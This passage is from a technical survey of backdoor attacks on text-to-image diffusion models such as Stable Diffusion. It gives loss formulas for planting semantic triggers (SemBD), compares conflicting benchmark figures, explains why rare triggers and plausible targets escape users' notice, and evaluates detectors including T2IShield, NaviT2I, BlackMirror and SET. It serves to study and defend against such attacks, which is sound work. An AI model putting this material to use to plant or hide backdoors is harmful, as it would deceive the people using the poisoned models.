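The same holds for the values, with $W_V$ in place of $W_K$. If the queries and embeddings stay within a certain size, the outputs of cross-attention, $A(y)$ and $A(y')$, also stay close:

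$$\lVert A(y)-A(y')\rVert\le\varepsilon\big(C_1\lVert W_V\rVert+C_2\lVert W_K\rVert\,\lVert W_V\rVert\big)$$

$C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The first term covers the change in the values that the regions blend, and the second covers the change in each token's weight. If $\varepsilon$ is small, an edit that works for one version should therefore work for the other.

This argument assumes, rather than proves, that paraphrases have similar embeddings. It also applies to any two prompts with similar embeddings, even if they mean different things. For example, "A dog in the yard chased a butterfly" describes a different scene from the trigger, but its embedding is also close to the trigger's. The similarity that lets new paraphrases activate the backdoor can therefore let the wrong prompts activate it too.

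### Training on incomplete combinations

SemBD leaves the text encoder alone and retrains the cross-attention matrices in the denoiser, the same ones that EvilEdit changes. Its backdoor loss is

$$L_{\text{backdoor}}=\sum_i\Big(\alpha_K\lVert W_K^*c_i-W_Kt\rVert^2+\alpha_V\lVert W_V^*c_i-W_Vt\rVert^2\Big)$$

Here $c_i$ is the embedding of one version of the trigger sentence and $t$ is the embedding of the target text. As in EvilEdit's formula, asterisks mark the altered matrices. The weights $\alpha_K$ and $\alpha_V$ set the relative importance of keys and values. For a single sentence, this objective is almost the same as EvilEdit's. SemBD sums the loss over several versions so that the edit fits their shared meaning rather than one particular wording. With only a few versions, the success rate was low or unstable.

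This loss doesn't restrict what happens to other prompts. "The cat in the yard" has much in common with the full sentence, so an edit that moves the full sentence towards the target tends to move the fragment as well. Chen and colleagues therefore add a second loss for incomplete combinations:

$$L_{\text{partial}}=\sum_j\Big(\alpha_K\lVert W_K^*r_j-W_Kr_j\rVert^2+\alpha_V\lVert W_V^*r_j-W_Vr_j\rVert^2\Big)$$

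Each $r_j$ is the embedding of a fragment, a run of consecutive words that comes from one of the trigger sentences but lacks at least one element. The loss penalises any difference between the altered and original models' keys and values for that fragment. It extends the idea of EvilEdit's whitelist from single words to longer phrases. Training includes fragments of many lengths, since nearly complete ones are the hardest to separate from the trigger.

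The total loss is $L_{\text{backdoor}}+\lambda L_{\text{partial}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. To make both terms small, the altered matrices must respond to embedding features that are present only when all four elements are. The table shows the effect of different values of $\lambda$.

| Penalty for incomplete combinations | Stable Diffusion 1.5: success / false triggers | Stable Diffusion XL: success / false triggers |
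|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 77.8% | 100% / 80.9% |
| Weak | 100% / 27.9% | 100% / 29.8% |
| Moderate | 100% / 3.0% | 100% / 5.7% |
| Strongest tested | 95.9% / 0.3% | 84.7% / 10.0% |

Without the penalty, activating the backdoor hardly required a combination. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the strongest penalty made the trigger more precise than the moderate penalty did, but the attack succeeded less often. On Stable Diffusion XL, it made both precision and the success rate worse. Chen and colleagues say the attack succeeds less often because too strong a penalty makes the region of embeddings that activates the backdoor too small.

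### Which missing element matters

The 3.0% figure is optimistic because the researchers measured it on the same kind of fragments that the model had learned to ignore. They also ran a harder test with new, complete sentences that each lacked one or more elements of the trigger, using 100 prompts of each type. The table shows how often these prompts activated the backdoor in the models trained with the moderate penalty.

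| Missing from the prompt | Example | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | A cat suddenly chased the small butterfly | 17.8% | 30.0% |
| Action | In the yard, this cat is with the butterfly | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| Subject | In the yard, the small butterfly quickly flies off | 7.0% | 37.8% |
| Object | The cat in the yard moved around playfully | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Two elements | The cat is in the yard | 0.0% | 2.0% |
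| Nothing, but the scene is slightly different | A dog in the yard chased a butterfly | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The backdoor activated most often on Stable Diffusion 1.5 when the prompt left out only the scene, and on Stable Diffusion XL when the prompt left out the subject. With 100 prompts of each type, the gap between the two highest rates on each model is small enough to be due to chance. Prompts on unrelated subjects never activated the backdoor on either model.

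Leaving out the scene matters most in practice, because someone who wants a picture of a cat chasing a butterfly may well not mention a yard. That person would get the target in about one in six pictures on version 1.5 and almost one in three on XL. The attacker therefore can't assume that only people who describe the whole scene will find the backdoor.

Chen and colleagues say that prompts less similar to the trigger generally activate the backdoor less often. This holds at the extremes, but similarity doesn't explain the differences between prompts that are each missing one element. On Stable Diffusion XL, prompts without the action were the most similar to the trigger, with an average CLIP similarity of 0.93. They activated the backdoor only about a third as often as prompts without the subject, which had a similarity of 0.91.

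The butterfly seems to matter more than the cat. Removing the butterfly almost disabled the backdoor on both models, while prompts without the cat still triggered it fairly often on XL (37.8%). That rate is more surprising because those prompts usually lack the chase as well, since a butterfly that "flies off" isn't being chased, so they are missing two elements by the researchers' definition. The other prompts with two missing elements tend to describe still scenes, such as "The butterfly is in the backyard", so some kind of movement may be enough to replace the chase.

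None of the test categories reverses the roles, as in "A butterfly chased the cat in the yard", which contains the same concepts but describes a different event. If that sentence activated the backdoor, the trigger would be closer to a set of concepts than to a meaning.

The results for the second model may also apply to a particular variant. DPAS-Lab's public code, *SemBD*, loads SDXL-Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion XL that generates pictures in far fewer steps.

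### Everyday scenes as triggers

The researchers tested five pairs of trigger and target on each model, and the success rate averaged more than 99%. In one pair, the trigger describes a man holding an umbrella on the street, and the target is a pizza and a drink on a table. In another, the trigger describes a dog chasing a ball in the park, and the target is a soldier with a rifle on a battlefield. Two more pairs use a bird on a branch as the trigger, and their targets are a firefighter spraying a house and a child with a gun in a school.

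Many people might request these scenes, so users would activate the backdoor by accident. They would notice it immediately, because nothing in the picture would match the prompt. Many other prompts also describe nearly the same scenes. For example, "a bird in a tree" leaves out only the branch, and a prompt about a man with an umbrella often won't mention the street. The detailed false trigger rates are for the cat and the butterfly, so they don't show how precise these other triggers are.

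Chen and colleagues consider an organisation that downloads a model to generate training data for other software. People may not look at the pictures it generates. If the organisation requests the same scene in many different wordings, it would activate the backdoor repeatedly, but it might never use a trigger made of one fixed phrase. Both SemBD and IBA are also designed to reduce the internal traces that detectors check for.

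### Two measurements of the same attack

When Chen and colleagues compared SemBD with earlier attacks, they got much worse results for IBA than Zhang and colleagues had reported. The table shows success on triggered prompts and FID on clean prompts for the attacks that both teams measured.

| Attack | IBA paper: success / FID | SemBD paper: success / FID |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – / 19.1 | – / 24.5 |
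| IBA | 97.5% / 20.8 | 66.2% / 48.7 |
| Rickrolling the Artist | 97.3% / 72.1 | 97.6% / 24.8 |
| VillanDiffusion | 99.5% / 20.3 | 90.8% / 24.5 |
| EvilEdit | 75.8% / 19.1 | 100% / 24.2 |
| BadT2I | 65.5% / 18.3 | 53.6% / 24.4 |

Part of the difference in FID comes from the size of the tests. Zhang and colleagues used 30,000 captions and Chen and colleagues used 5,000, and FID tends to be higher with fewer pictures, which may explain why even the original model scored worse in the second paper. But IBA raised FID by less than 2 points in one test and by 24 in the other, and the number of captions can't explain a gap that large. The version of Stable Diffusion probably doesn't explain it either, because the two versions used, 1.4 and 1.5, have the same text encoder, which is the only part that IBA alters.

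The second team's copy of IBA seems to have been badly damaged. The CLIP similarity between clean prompts and their pictures was 15.9, versus 26.4 for the original model, so the pictures often had little to do with the prompts.

Chen and colleagues attribute the damage to the attack's location, arguing that changes to the text encoder can distort clean prompts, as Chen and Zhu also found. But location alone can't explain it, because Rickrolling the Artist also alters the encoder and did almost no damage by the same measures in the SemBD paper.

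IBA's clean examples may explain the damage better. Rickrolling the Artist preserves the encoder's normal behavior by training on ordinary captions from the web, while IBA uses altered versions of its own trigger sentences. These are a narrow sample of what people write, so training on them does less to preserve the encoder's response to other prompts. Zhang and colleagues measured their FID of 20.8 on ordinary photo captions, so the damage isn't inevitable, but it may depend heavily on how the training goes.

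Their own experiments support this. FID rose to 51 when they gave the backdoor loss too much weight, and to almost 60 when they slightly increased the share of triggered sentences in the training data. FID also fluctuated during training and settled only towards the end. A team that trained IBA under somewhat different conditions could easily get an FID of 48.7.

This doesn't explain the lower success rate, because the run with an FID of almost 60 still succeeded 98% of the time. The way successes were counted might explain it. DPAS-Lab's code uses an image classifier to score targets that are single objects, such as a revolver. IBA's original targets were whole scenes, such as a blonde woman in a hat near a beach, which don't fit a single category. If Chen and colleagues scored such scenes with a classifier, they could have counted images that matched the target as failures. They don't report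 which target they used for IBA or how they judged success.

The wording of the test prompts could also matter. IBA is supposed to stop working when a sentence has an extra word, so a test set that restored the missing "the" in some sentences would lower the success rate. The lower rate would correctly measure how the attack performs on natural English, but not on its own trigger.

Chen and colleagues were also comparing a rival method with their own. Even honest researchers usually spend far more time adjusting their own method than rival methods, and they have less reason to look for a mistake when a rival does badly. The IBA paper has the same problem, since it reports a far worse FID for Rickrolling the Artist than other teams do. In both papers, the attack that produces by far the worst pictures is a rival that retrains the text encoder.

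The figures from Zhang and colleagues are therefore best read as what IBA can achieve when its designers train it, and those from Chen and colleagues as what another team achieved with it. Chen and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that an attacker could easily reproduce the original figures, but they don't show that those figures are wrong. A team with no attack of its own to promote could resolve the disagreement by testing both methods with the same prompts and the same judge, as Lin and colleagues did for older attacks.

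## Why ordinary use seldom reveals a backdoor

Anyone who uses a backdoored model will mostly see ordinary pictures. To discover the backdoor by accident, a user has to enter the trigger, notice something wrong with the picture, and suspect the model rather than bad luck. Different attacks make different steps unlikely.

| Attack | Trigger | Would a user enter it by accident? | What looks wrong |
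|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling the Artist (whole prompt) | Look-alike letter | Hardly ever in English, except in copied text | Everything |
| BadT2I (patch) | Invisible character | Hardly ever, except in copied text | A patch in the corner |
| IBA | Rare sentence structure | Seldom | Everything |
| SemBD | An everyday scene | Sometimes | Everything |
| Backdooring Bias | Two ordinary words | Seldom | Nothing the prompt rules out |
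| EvilEdit | "beautiful cat" | Often | A zebra instead of a cat |

A backdoor can go unnoticed if its trigger is rare or its target image looks natural. In EvilEdit's main example, the trigger "beautiful cat" produces a zebra. People often ask for a beautiful cat and would easily notice a zebra, so users would probably complain about that model soon after its release.

### The chance of entering the trigger

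Suppose that a fraction $p$ of all prompts contains the trigger. If a tester enters $n$ prompts chosen at random, the probability that at least one of them contains it is

$$P=1-(1-p)^n$$

If one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, a test of 10,000 prompts has about a 9.5% chance of including it. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300,000 prompts, or roughly $3/p$, where $p$ is the fraction of prompts that contain the trigger. At ten seconds per picture, one graphics card would take five weeks to generate the pictures, and someone would still have to look at them.

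Random prompts are a poor way to look for a single-character trigger. Struppek and colleagues list 17 characters that could stand in for a Latin "o", and a tester could try them all in 17 prompts. But ordinary users are unlikely to come across the trigger, as are testers who don't know what kind of trigger to look for.

A trigger made of two common words might seem much easier to type by accident. Naseh and colleagues counted how many captions in LAION-400M contained both words of their triggers. If the pairs were as common in prompts as in LAION-400M captions, the odds of a prompt containing each pair would be as follows.

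| Pair | Captions with both words | Chance of a hit in 10,000 prompts | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, eating | 1,873 | 4.6% | 640,000 |
| president, writing | 1,005 | 2.5% | 1.2 million |
| doctor, reading | 791 | 2.0% | 1.5 million |
| Einstein, writing | 88 | 0.2% | 14 million |
| professor, cinematic | 7 | 0.02% | 170 million |

Each of the five pairs appears in fewer than one in 100,000 captions, because two common words may still seldom appear together. But captions differ from prompts. "Cinematic" is popular in prompts but unusual in web captions, so the last row probably makes that trigger look much safer from accidental discovery than it is. Still, the pairs seem to be rare in prompts too, since Naseh and colleagues couldn't find enough real prompts containing them for their tests.

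The more common a trigger is, the fewer test prompts are needed to encounter it. If a trigger pair appears in one prompt out of 1,000, about 3,000 test prompts give a 95% chance of including it at least once. If one prompt in 50 contained "high-quality", the trigger in one of the adapter attacks, about 150 test prompts would give the same chance.

An imprecise trigger also makes discovery more likely. SemBD's backdoor activated on 17.8% of prompts that described a cat chasing a butterfly but left out the yard. Suppose that one prompt in a million describes the full scene and ten in a million leave out the yard. The incomplete prompts would then activate the backdoor almost twice as often as the complete ones, and a tester would need about 1.1 million prompts, instead of 3 million, for a 95% chance of activating it at least once.

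With enough users, somebody will enter even a rare trigger, but that person is unlikely to recognize a backdoor from one strange picture. If a popular model receives a million prompts a day and one in 100,000 contains the trigger, about ten people a day will get a strange picture, and each will see only their own.

### Clean prompts give normal pictures

When a prompt doesn't contain the trigger, users have little reason to complain about a backdoored model's pictures. Lin and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether pictures from such clean prompts showed everything the prompt asked for. For "three black dogs", it would check for a dog, for three dogs and for a black dog. The table gives the results for five attacks that turn a dog into a cat.

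| Attack | Requested details shown | FID | LPIPS (change from the original's pictures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalization with Textual Inversion | 84.3% | 18.4 | 0.006 |
| BadT2I | 83.9% | 18.0 | 0.21 |
| Rickrolling the Artist | 83.4% | 19.3 | 0.17 |
| EvilEdit | 83.0% | 17.7 | 0.18 |
| Personalization with DreamBooth | 70.9% | 38.3 | 0.59 |

The Textual Inversion attack leaves clean pictures almost unchanged, so its scores are a good substitute for the original model's. BadT2I, Rickrolling the Artist and EvilEdit score within 1.3 percentage points of it. Their LPIPS values show that they do change individual pictures, but a user would have to compare the old and new versions side by side to notice. Only the DreamBooth attack produces pictures so poor that users would probably notice, though they might blame careless training.

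### One odd picture proves little

Even the nearly unaltered model left out about one requested detail in six. Some of these apparent omissions are probably mistakes by GPT-4o, but people who use image generators are accustomed to missing objects and wrong colours and usually just try again.

A rare trigger produces only a tiny share of the bad pictures a user sees. Suppose an unaltered model gets one picture in 100 badly wrong, and a backdoored version has a trigger that appears in one prompt in 100,000 and works nearly every time. Only about one in 1,000 of the backdoored model's bad pictures would come from the backdoor, so a user who attributed any one of them to chance would almost always be right.

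Running the same prompt again gives better evidence than a single picture. New starting noise often removes an ordinary mistake, but the trigger is still in the prompt. The backdoor in Rickrolling the Artist would produce its target again more than nine times out of ten, so a user who got Rick Astley three times in a row would stop attributing it to chance. BadT2I is harder to catch this way because its swap from dog to cat worked in only 25 to 40% of the benchmark's pictures. The second attempt would probably show a dog, and the user would forget about the cat. Researchers consider a low success rate a weakness in an attack, but it also makes the backdoor look more like an ordinary fault.

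### Details the prompt leaves open

Repeating the prompt is less useful when the target is something the user never specified. When Naseh and colleagues tested varied prompts about a president writing, 12.0% of the clean model's pictures and 64.6% of the backdoored model's showed a bald man with a red tie. If each picture is an independent draw at these rates, the chance that at least five of ten pictures show such a man is about 90% for the backdoored model and about 0.4% for the clean model.

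Ten pictures would thus be enough to reveal the backdoor to someone who was counting bald men with red ties and knew the normal rate, but an ordinary user does neither. The evidence is also much weaker when the clean model often draws the same detail. For the old Chinese person, the rate was 43.9% with the clean model and 68.8% with the backdoored one. Seven or more old people would appear in 62% of sets of ten from the backdoored model, but also in 9% of sets from the clean one.

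A backdoor's target can be consistent with the prompt and still look odd. Lin and colleagues adapted two existing attacks to add things to a picture, so that a triggered prompt about a dog produced three dogs, or a dog and a zebra. A request for a dog in a park doesn't rule out a zebra, but one would look out of place. To go unnoticed, the added detail also has to suit the scene, so ties, logos and people's ages hide a backdoor better than animals do.

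### How averages hide damage

Researchers usually judge clean behaviour by averages over thousands of captions, which can miss a change that affects only a few prompts. Suppose 50 captions out of 10,000 ask for a black-and-white photo, and the similarity between those prompts and their pictures falls from 0.30 to 0.20. The average over all captions falls only from 0.3000 to 0.2995.

FID dilutes such a change even more. In its first term, let $a$ be the difference between the averages for real and generated pictures before the attack. If the attack changes a share $s$ of the pictures and shifts them by $\delta$ on average, the term becomes

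$$\lVert a+s\delta\rVert^2=\lVert a\rVert^2+2s\,a\cdot\delta+s^2\lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

With 50 pictures out of 10,000, $s$ is 0.005 and $s^2$ is 0.000025, so even a large shift adds little. The middle part can also be negative if the damaged pictures, as a group, move towards the average of the real ones, and FID can then improve.

Even if a model drew cats for 50 prompts about dogs and dogs for 50 similar prompts about cats, its FID would hardly change.

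When Struppek and colleagues raised the weight of the backdoor loss relative to the utility loss, FID improved while the encoder got worse.

| Weight of the backdoor loss | FID | ImageNet accuracy | Similarity to the original embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original encoder | 17.05 | 69.8% | 1.00 |
| Usual weight | 17.54 | 69.2% | 0.98 |
| 50 times the usual weight | 16.39 | 65.8% | 0.90 |
| 100 times the usual weight | 140.91 | 8.8% | 0.40 |

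At 50 times the usual weight, the backdoored encoder had a better FID than the original, although it recognised fewer objects and its embeddings had moved away from the original ones. The damage showed up in FID only when the encoder had almost stopped working. To the researchers' surprise, FID also improved as they added more whole-prompt backdoors to one encoder.

### Drift around the target

Chen and Zhu looked for damage where an average would miss it, in clean prompts related to the attacker's target. They call this damage semantic drift, and they measure it for a prompt $x$ as

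$$\text{drift}(x)=1-\cos\big(E(x),\tilde E(x)\big)$$

The drift between the original text encoder $E$ and the backdoored encoder $\tilde E$ is zero when their embeddings of a prompt point in the same direction. Struppek and colleagues measured drift in roughly this way on ordinary captions, and the average was only 0.02.

The main experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the version of Rickrolling that adds an attribute, with "black and white photo" as the target. Chen and Zhu combined 20 subjects, such as a woman, a bridge and a robot, with six phrases related to the target, such as "grayscale photo", to make 120 related prompts. The 120 control prompts used neutral words such as "photo". None of the prompts contained the trigger. The clean and backdoored models generated pictures from the same prompts and the same starting noise, and an unaltered copy of CLIP scored how well each picture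 matched its prompt.

On average, the related prompts drifted 9.43 times as far as the controls. In similar tests, the ratio was 3.17 for a backdoor that made pictures blurry and 1.50 for one that added the concept of a dog. Because the controls hardly moved, these ratios can exaggerate a small effect, but the black-and-white backdoor also changed the pictures. CLIP similarity fell by up to 33.4% for the related prompts and stayed about the same for the controls, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001). In one example, a request for a black-and-white photo of a cat produced a colour picture.

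It may seem strange that a backdoor meant to add a style should make the model worse at that style. Chen and Zhu explain it by looking at how the drift changes from one prompt to the next. Let $\Delta(x)=\tilde E(x)-E(x)$ be the shift in a prompt's embedding. For a prompt that differs from the target text $x_0$ by a small amount $\delta$, the shift is approximately

$$\Delta(x_0+\delta)\approx\Delta(x_0)+J\,\delta$$

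where the matrix $J$ describes how quickly the shift changes as the prompt changes. They argue that training pulls all the triggered prompts towards the target, while the utility loss tries to keep clean prompts where they were. The target text itself then moves little, but $J$ becomes large, and prompts close to the target get pushed aside. Their measurements agree with this. Near the target, small changes in wording altered the shift more than elsewhere, and the shifts were concentrated in a few directions.

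The cat example fits this account less well, because its prompt contained the exact target phrase. Another, simpler cause may be that the utility loss protects only what its captions mention, and few ordinary captions mention black-and-white photos.

The evidence for drift around objects is much weaker. For the dog backdoor, CLIP similarity changed no more for related prompts than for unrelated controls (p = 0.83). Chen and Zhu point to severe failures among the worst-affected prompts, but their figures hardly support this. At the cutoff for the worst 5% of prompts, similarity had fallen by 0.026 for related prompts and 0.023 for unrelated ones. For the worst 1%, it fell slightly more for the unrelated prompts.

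Drift also depends on how the attacker changes the encoder. When Chen and Zhu planted a black-and-white backdoor with Textual Inversion, which trains only one new embedding, most clean prompts were unaffected. They didn't test attacks on the denoiser, such as EvilEdit, whose side effects should be worst near the trigger rather than the target.

### The dispute over Rickrolling's clean pictures

Later papers disagree about whether the Rickrolling the Artist attack also damages the model more generally. The table shows the FID that five teams measured on clean prompts.

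| Measured by | Original model | With Rickrolling | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Struppek and colleagues | 17.05 | 17.54 | 0.49 |
| Wang, Guo and colleagues (EvilEdit) | 16.16 | 17.11 | 0.95 |
| Guo and colleagues (REDEditing) | 19.5 | 30.1 | 10.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues (IBA) | 19.08 | 72.05 | 52.97 |
| Chen and colleagues (SemBD) | 24.49 | 24.81 | 0.32 |

The two Rickrolling models in the benchmark by Lin and colleagues also scored low, at 19.25 and 19.05, close to the 18.44 of the nearly unaltered Textual Inversion model.

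As with the disputed figures for IBA, the number of test captions can't explain a gap this large. The model version doesn't explain it either, since Zhang and colleagues attacked Stable Diffusion 1.4, as Struppek and colleagues had.

Zhang and colleagues also kept the original balance between the two losses but used half as many clean captions in each training step. That might do some harm, but hardly this much, since the encoder still worked well in Struppek and colleagues' tests when the backdoor loss had ten times its usual weight.

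An FID of 72 is more typical of an encoder that has partly collapsed. Zhang and colleagues trained four models for each attack. If 72.05 is the average of the four, one failed model with an FID of about 230 could account for it. They don't report each model's result, so this is only a guess. Three other teams and the benchmark found an increase of about one point or less, so the figure is best treated as the result of a bad training run, not as a typical effect of the attack. The increase of 10.6 is also doubtful, because every attack looked unusually harmful in that test.

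However, the low figures don't disprove semantic drift, because the black-and-white backdoor could spoil every request for a black-and-white photo without noticeably changing an average over thousands of ordinary captions.

### What a user could see without the original model

A user could recognise damage as severe as an FID of 72 without the original model for comparison. Even at an FID of 48.7, the pictures from Chen and colleagues' copy of IBA often had little to do with clean prompts. Most people would delete such a model, whether or not they suspected an attack.

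Semantic drift is harder to recognise. Measuring it requires comparing embeddings from the original and altered encoders, so a user who has only the altered one can't do it. The user can still see a colour picture where the prompt asked for black and white. Someone who often makes such pictures would notice that the model keeps failing, even with synonyms such as "grayscale" or "monochrome". But unaltered models have weak spots too, so the user would naturally conclude that this model is bad at black-and-white photos. The dog backdoor would usually leave no visible sign.

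If somebody did suspect tampering, the failures would point to the target and not the trigger. For example, trouble with black-and-white photos would not reveal which letter sets off the backdoor. Only people who request the target openly would notice the failures, and an attacker can choose a target that few people ask for.

A user who no longer has the original model can sometimes check a new copy against an old picture. Many programs save each picture's prompt and the number that fixes its starting noise. A user who made a picture before switching copies can enter both again with the same settings. If the copies are identical, the new picture should match the old one apart from small differences caused by software or hardware. A clear difference would show that the copies aren't the same, although a harmless update could be the reason.

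## What detectors look for, and how well they work

Most backdoor detectors examine one prompt at a time while the model is in use and flag prompts that seem to contain a trigger. Each looks for a trace that triggered prompts tend to leave in the model's calculations or pictures. These detectors don't need the original model for comparison.

The detection rate is the share of triggered prompts that a detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean prompts that it flags. Both depend on how high a prompt's suspicion score must be for the detector to flag it. Many papers therefore report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

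### Attention maps that become alike

In a picture of a dog on a beach generated without a trigger, the attention map for "dog" follows the animal and the map for "beach" covers the sand. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *T2IShield* that a trigger can erase these differences. If the trigger replaces the whole scene, the other words no longer correspond to separate parts of the image, and their maps take on the same shape as the trigger's.

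T2IShield averages each word's map over the 50 denoising steps and then measures how much the maps differ. Its simpler variant, FTT, calculates

$$F=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\lVert M^{(i)}-\bar M\rVert_F$$

where $M^{(i)}$ is the map of token $i$, $\bar M$ is the average of all $L$ maps, and the double bars give the square root of the summed squared differences. A low $F$ means that the maps are alike, so FTT flags the prompt. The second variant, CDA, examines how the maps vary together and passes the result to a classifier. The researchers trained this classifier on 3,000 clean and 3,000 triggered prompts, so CDA needs examples of known backdoors.

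The tests covered two attacks, Rickrolling the Artist and VillanDiffusion. FTT detected 97.8% of Rickrolling's triggered prompts and 95.8% of VillanDiffusion's, but a third of its alarms for VillanDiffusion were false. CDA reduced that to a fifth. The test triggers differed from those in CDA's training data, but the attacks were the same. When Wang and colleagues trained CDA only on VillanDiffusion, it detected just 67.6% of Rickrolling's triggered prompts.

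T2IShield can also search for the trigger within a flagged prompt. It splits the prompt in half, generates a picture from one or both halves, and keeps the half whose picture still resembles the one from the full prompt. It repeats this until one token is left. If neither half produces a similar picture, it treats the flag as a false alarm. The search takes about 39 seconds, so it makes sense only for prompts that have already been flagged.

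Both variants depend on the trigger taking over the whole picture. BadT2I's patch fills only one corner, and the words "dog" and "beach" still shape the rest of the image, so their attention maps stay different. A later method, DAA, follows the attention over time instead of averaging it. According to *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), DAA relies on an imbalance in how much attention goes to the marker that ends the prompt. In the paper's tests on five attacks, the better version of DAA had an average AUROC of 86.0%, compared with 69.3% for CDA.

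### Pictures that stay alike

UFID, which Guan and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, needs only the pictures a model generates. It makes several altered versions of the prompt, generates a picture from each, and measures how similar the pictures are. Changing a clean prompt normally changes the picture. If a backdoor makes the model always draw Rick Astley, the pictures stay alike as long as the changes leave the trigger intact. UFID sets its similarity threshold using a few clean prompts.

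UFID works very well against VillanDiffusion, whose target is one fixed picture. It works poorly against BadT2I and EvilEdit, because a zebra in a kitchen and a zebra on a street don't look much alike as whole images. It can also raise false alarms, since some clean prompts, such as one for a famous painting, produce similar pictures every time.

### A word with too much influence

NaviT2I, a detector that Zhai and colleagues presented at ICCV 2025, tests a prompt's words one at a time. It replaces a word with a filler token, runs only the first denoising step, and measures how much the activity inside the denoiser changes. It skips very common words such as "the" because they would make impractical triggers.

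Removing an important word changes the activity in a clean model too. NaviT2I therefore divides the change in activity by the change in the prompt's embedding:

$$V_k=\frac{\delta(c,c_k)}{\lVert T(c)-T(c_k)\rVert_2}$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $c_k$ is the prompt without word $k$, $\delta$ is the change in activity summed over the layers, and $T$ is the text encoder. The final score is the largest $V_k$ divided by the average of the others, leaving out the highest quarter. A high score means one word has far more influence than the rest.

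This trace doesn't require the target to fill the picture. The table gives the AUROC from the researchers' own tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Attack | T2IShield (CDA) | UFID | NaviT2I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, whole prompt | 94.1% | 72.9% | 99.9% |
| Rickrolling, added attribute | 80.2% | 69.1% | 99.8% |
| BadT2I patch, invisible character | 62.1% | 47.6% | 97.0% |
| BadT2I patch, whole sentence | 70.7% | 62.4% | 89.7% |
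| VillanDiffusion, "kitty" | 92.6% | 95.7% | 98.9% |
| VillanDiffusion, "mignneko" | 98.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Personalization | 68.5% | 64.0% | 99.8% |
| EvilEdit | 57.8% | 42.7% | 85.5% |

NaviT2I does worst when the trigger spans several words, as in "beautiful cat" or the sentence "I like this photo." No single word stands out as much in these triggers.

The detector's threshold is the average score of clean prompts plus 1.2 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 11.5% of clean prompts will exceed it. Other teams measured false-alarm rates close to that, so the false alarms result mostly from the choice of threshold. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more triggers.

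GrainPS also works word by word, checking whether a word's projections in cross-attention still fit its meaning. *BlackMirror* lists an average detection rate of 91.0% and a false-alarm rate of 8.1% for GrainPS across four attacks. Against EvilEdit, which alters those projections directly, its detection rate was 90.6%, but its false-alarm rate was 17.3%.

### A picture that contradicts the prompt

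BlackMirror compares the objects in the prompt with the objects in the generated image. A language model lists the objects in the prompt, and a second model that can interpret images lists the objects in the picture. The second model does this several times, and BlackMirror keeps the objects that appear in at least half of its lists. If the prompt is "a dog under an umbrella" and the picture shows a cat under an umbrella, the comparison shows that the dog is missing and a cat has been added.

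Image generators also make such mistakes without a backdoor, so BlackMirror checks whether the mistake persists. It removes correctly drawn objects, such as the umbrella, from the prompt, generates five more pictures, and checks each one for a cat. A cat in every picture suggests a backdoor, because a random mistake usually disappears. This second stage reduced the average false-alarm rate from 93% to 15.1%. Separate checks look for patches and styles.

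Across eight attack variants on Stable Diffusion 1.5, BlackMirror detected 95.4% of triggered prompts on average. UFID, the other method that needs only pictures, detected 79.6% and falsely flagged 48.8% of clean prompts. The article puts BlackMirror's false-alarm rates for replaced objects below 5%, but its table gives 14.3% for BadT2I and 10.3% for EvilEdit. The percentages also seem to come from small samples. For instance, UFID's 60% false-alarm rate for Rickrolling best fits 9 false alarms among 15 clean prompts.

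The second stage treats objects the model draws correctly as unrelated to the trigger. This is wrong for the word pairs in *Backdooring Bias*. If "president" and "writing" together add a red tie, the president is drawn correctly, so BlackMirror may remove "president" and switch the backdoor off. The tie would then look like a random mistake. Even with both words in the prompt, the bald president with a red tie appeared in only 64.6% of pictures, so the chance of seeing him in all five is about 11%. A tool that counts how often a detail appears, such as AutoDebias, is a better choice for this kind of backdoor.

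### Learning what normal looks like

Two detectors from 2026 learn how the model handles clean prompts and flag anything that differs enough. This is meant to keep them from depending on one kind of abnormality.

The first is SET, by Li and colleagues. It multiplies the attention scores $S$ by a factor $\lambda$ before the softmax, so the output of cross-attention becomes

$$R^{\lambda}=\text{softmax}(\lambda S)\,V$$

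A large $\lambda$ focuses each region of the picture on its best-matching token, while a small one spreads the attention more evenly. SET tries five values of $\lambda$ during the first five denoising steps and records how far each output moves from the normal one. A small network, trained on 1,000 clean prompts, maps these changes to a point. It is trained to place the points for most clean prompts inside a sphere, and SET flags any prompt whose point falls outside.

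The researchers support this with a theorem. Near $\lambda=1$, the average change in the output is approximately $\Gamma(\lambda-1)^2$, so a detector can tell clean prompts from triggered ones if the coefficient $\Gamma$ differs between them. But the theorem assumes this difference without showing why a backdoor would cause it. It also applies only near $\lambda=1$, while the experiments use factors up to 20, so the evidence for the claim comes from the experiments.

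In those tests, SET had an average AUROC of 95.1% over five attacks. Its clearest gain was on IBA, the attack triggered by sentence structure, where it reached 92.9%, compared with 78.3% for the next-best method. But its accuracy on IBA was only 64.9%, when guessing would give 50%. SET ranked the prompts well, but the boundary it had learned from clean prompts was in the wrong place. Correcting the boundary would require examples of triggered prompts, which a real defender wouldn't have.

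SET's AUROC for EvilEdit, 83.4%, may also be inflated. All the triggered prompts in that test mentioned a cat, while the clean ones were random captions, so a detector could score well partly by recognising cats. Zhai and colleagues avoided this by using captions about cats for both groups.

The second method is NDDL, from *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, which appeared in September 2026. At each denoising step, NDDL summarises the attention, the compressed picture and the predicted noise in a few numbers. A network trained on clean prompts predicts how these numbers will change by the next step. NDDL averages the prediction errors over short runs of steps and flags a prompt if the highest average exceeds a threshold.

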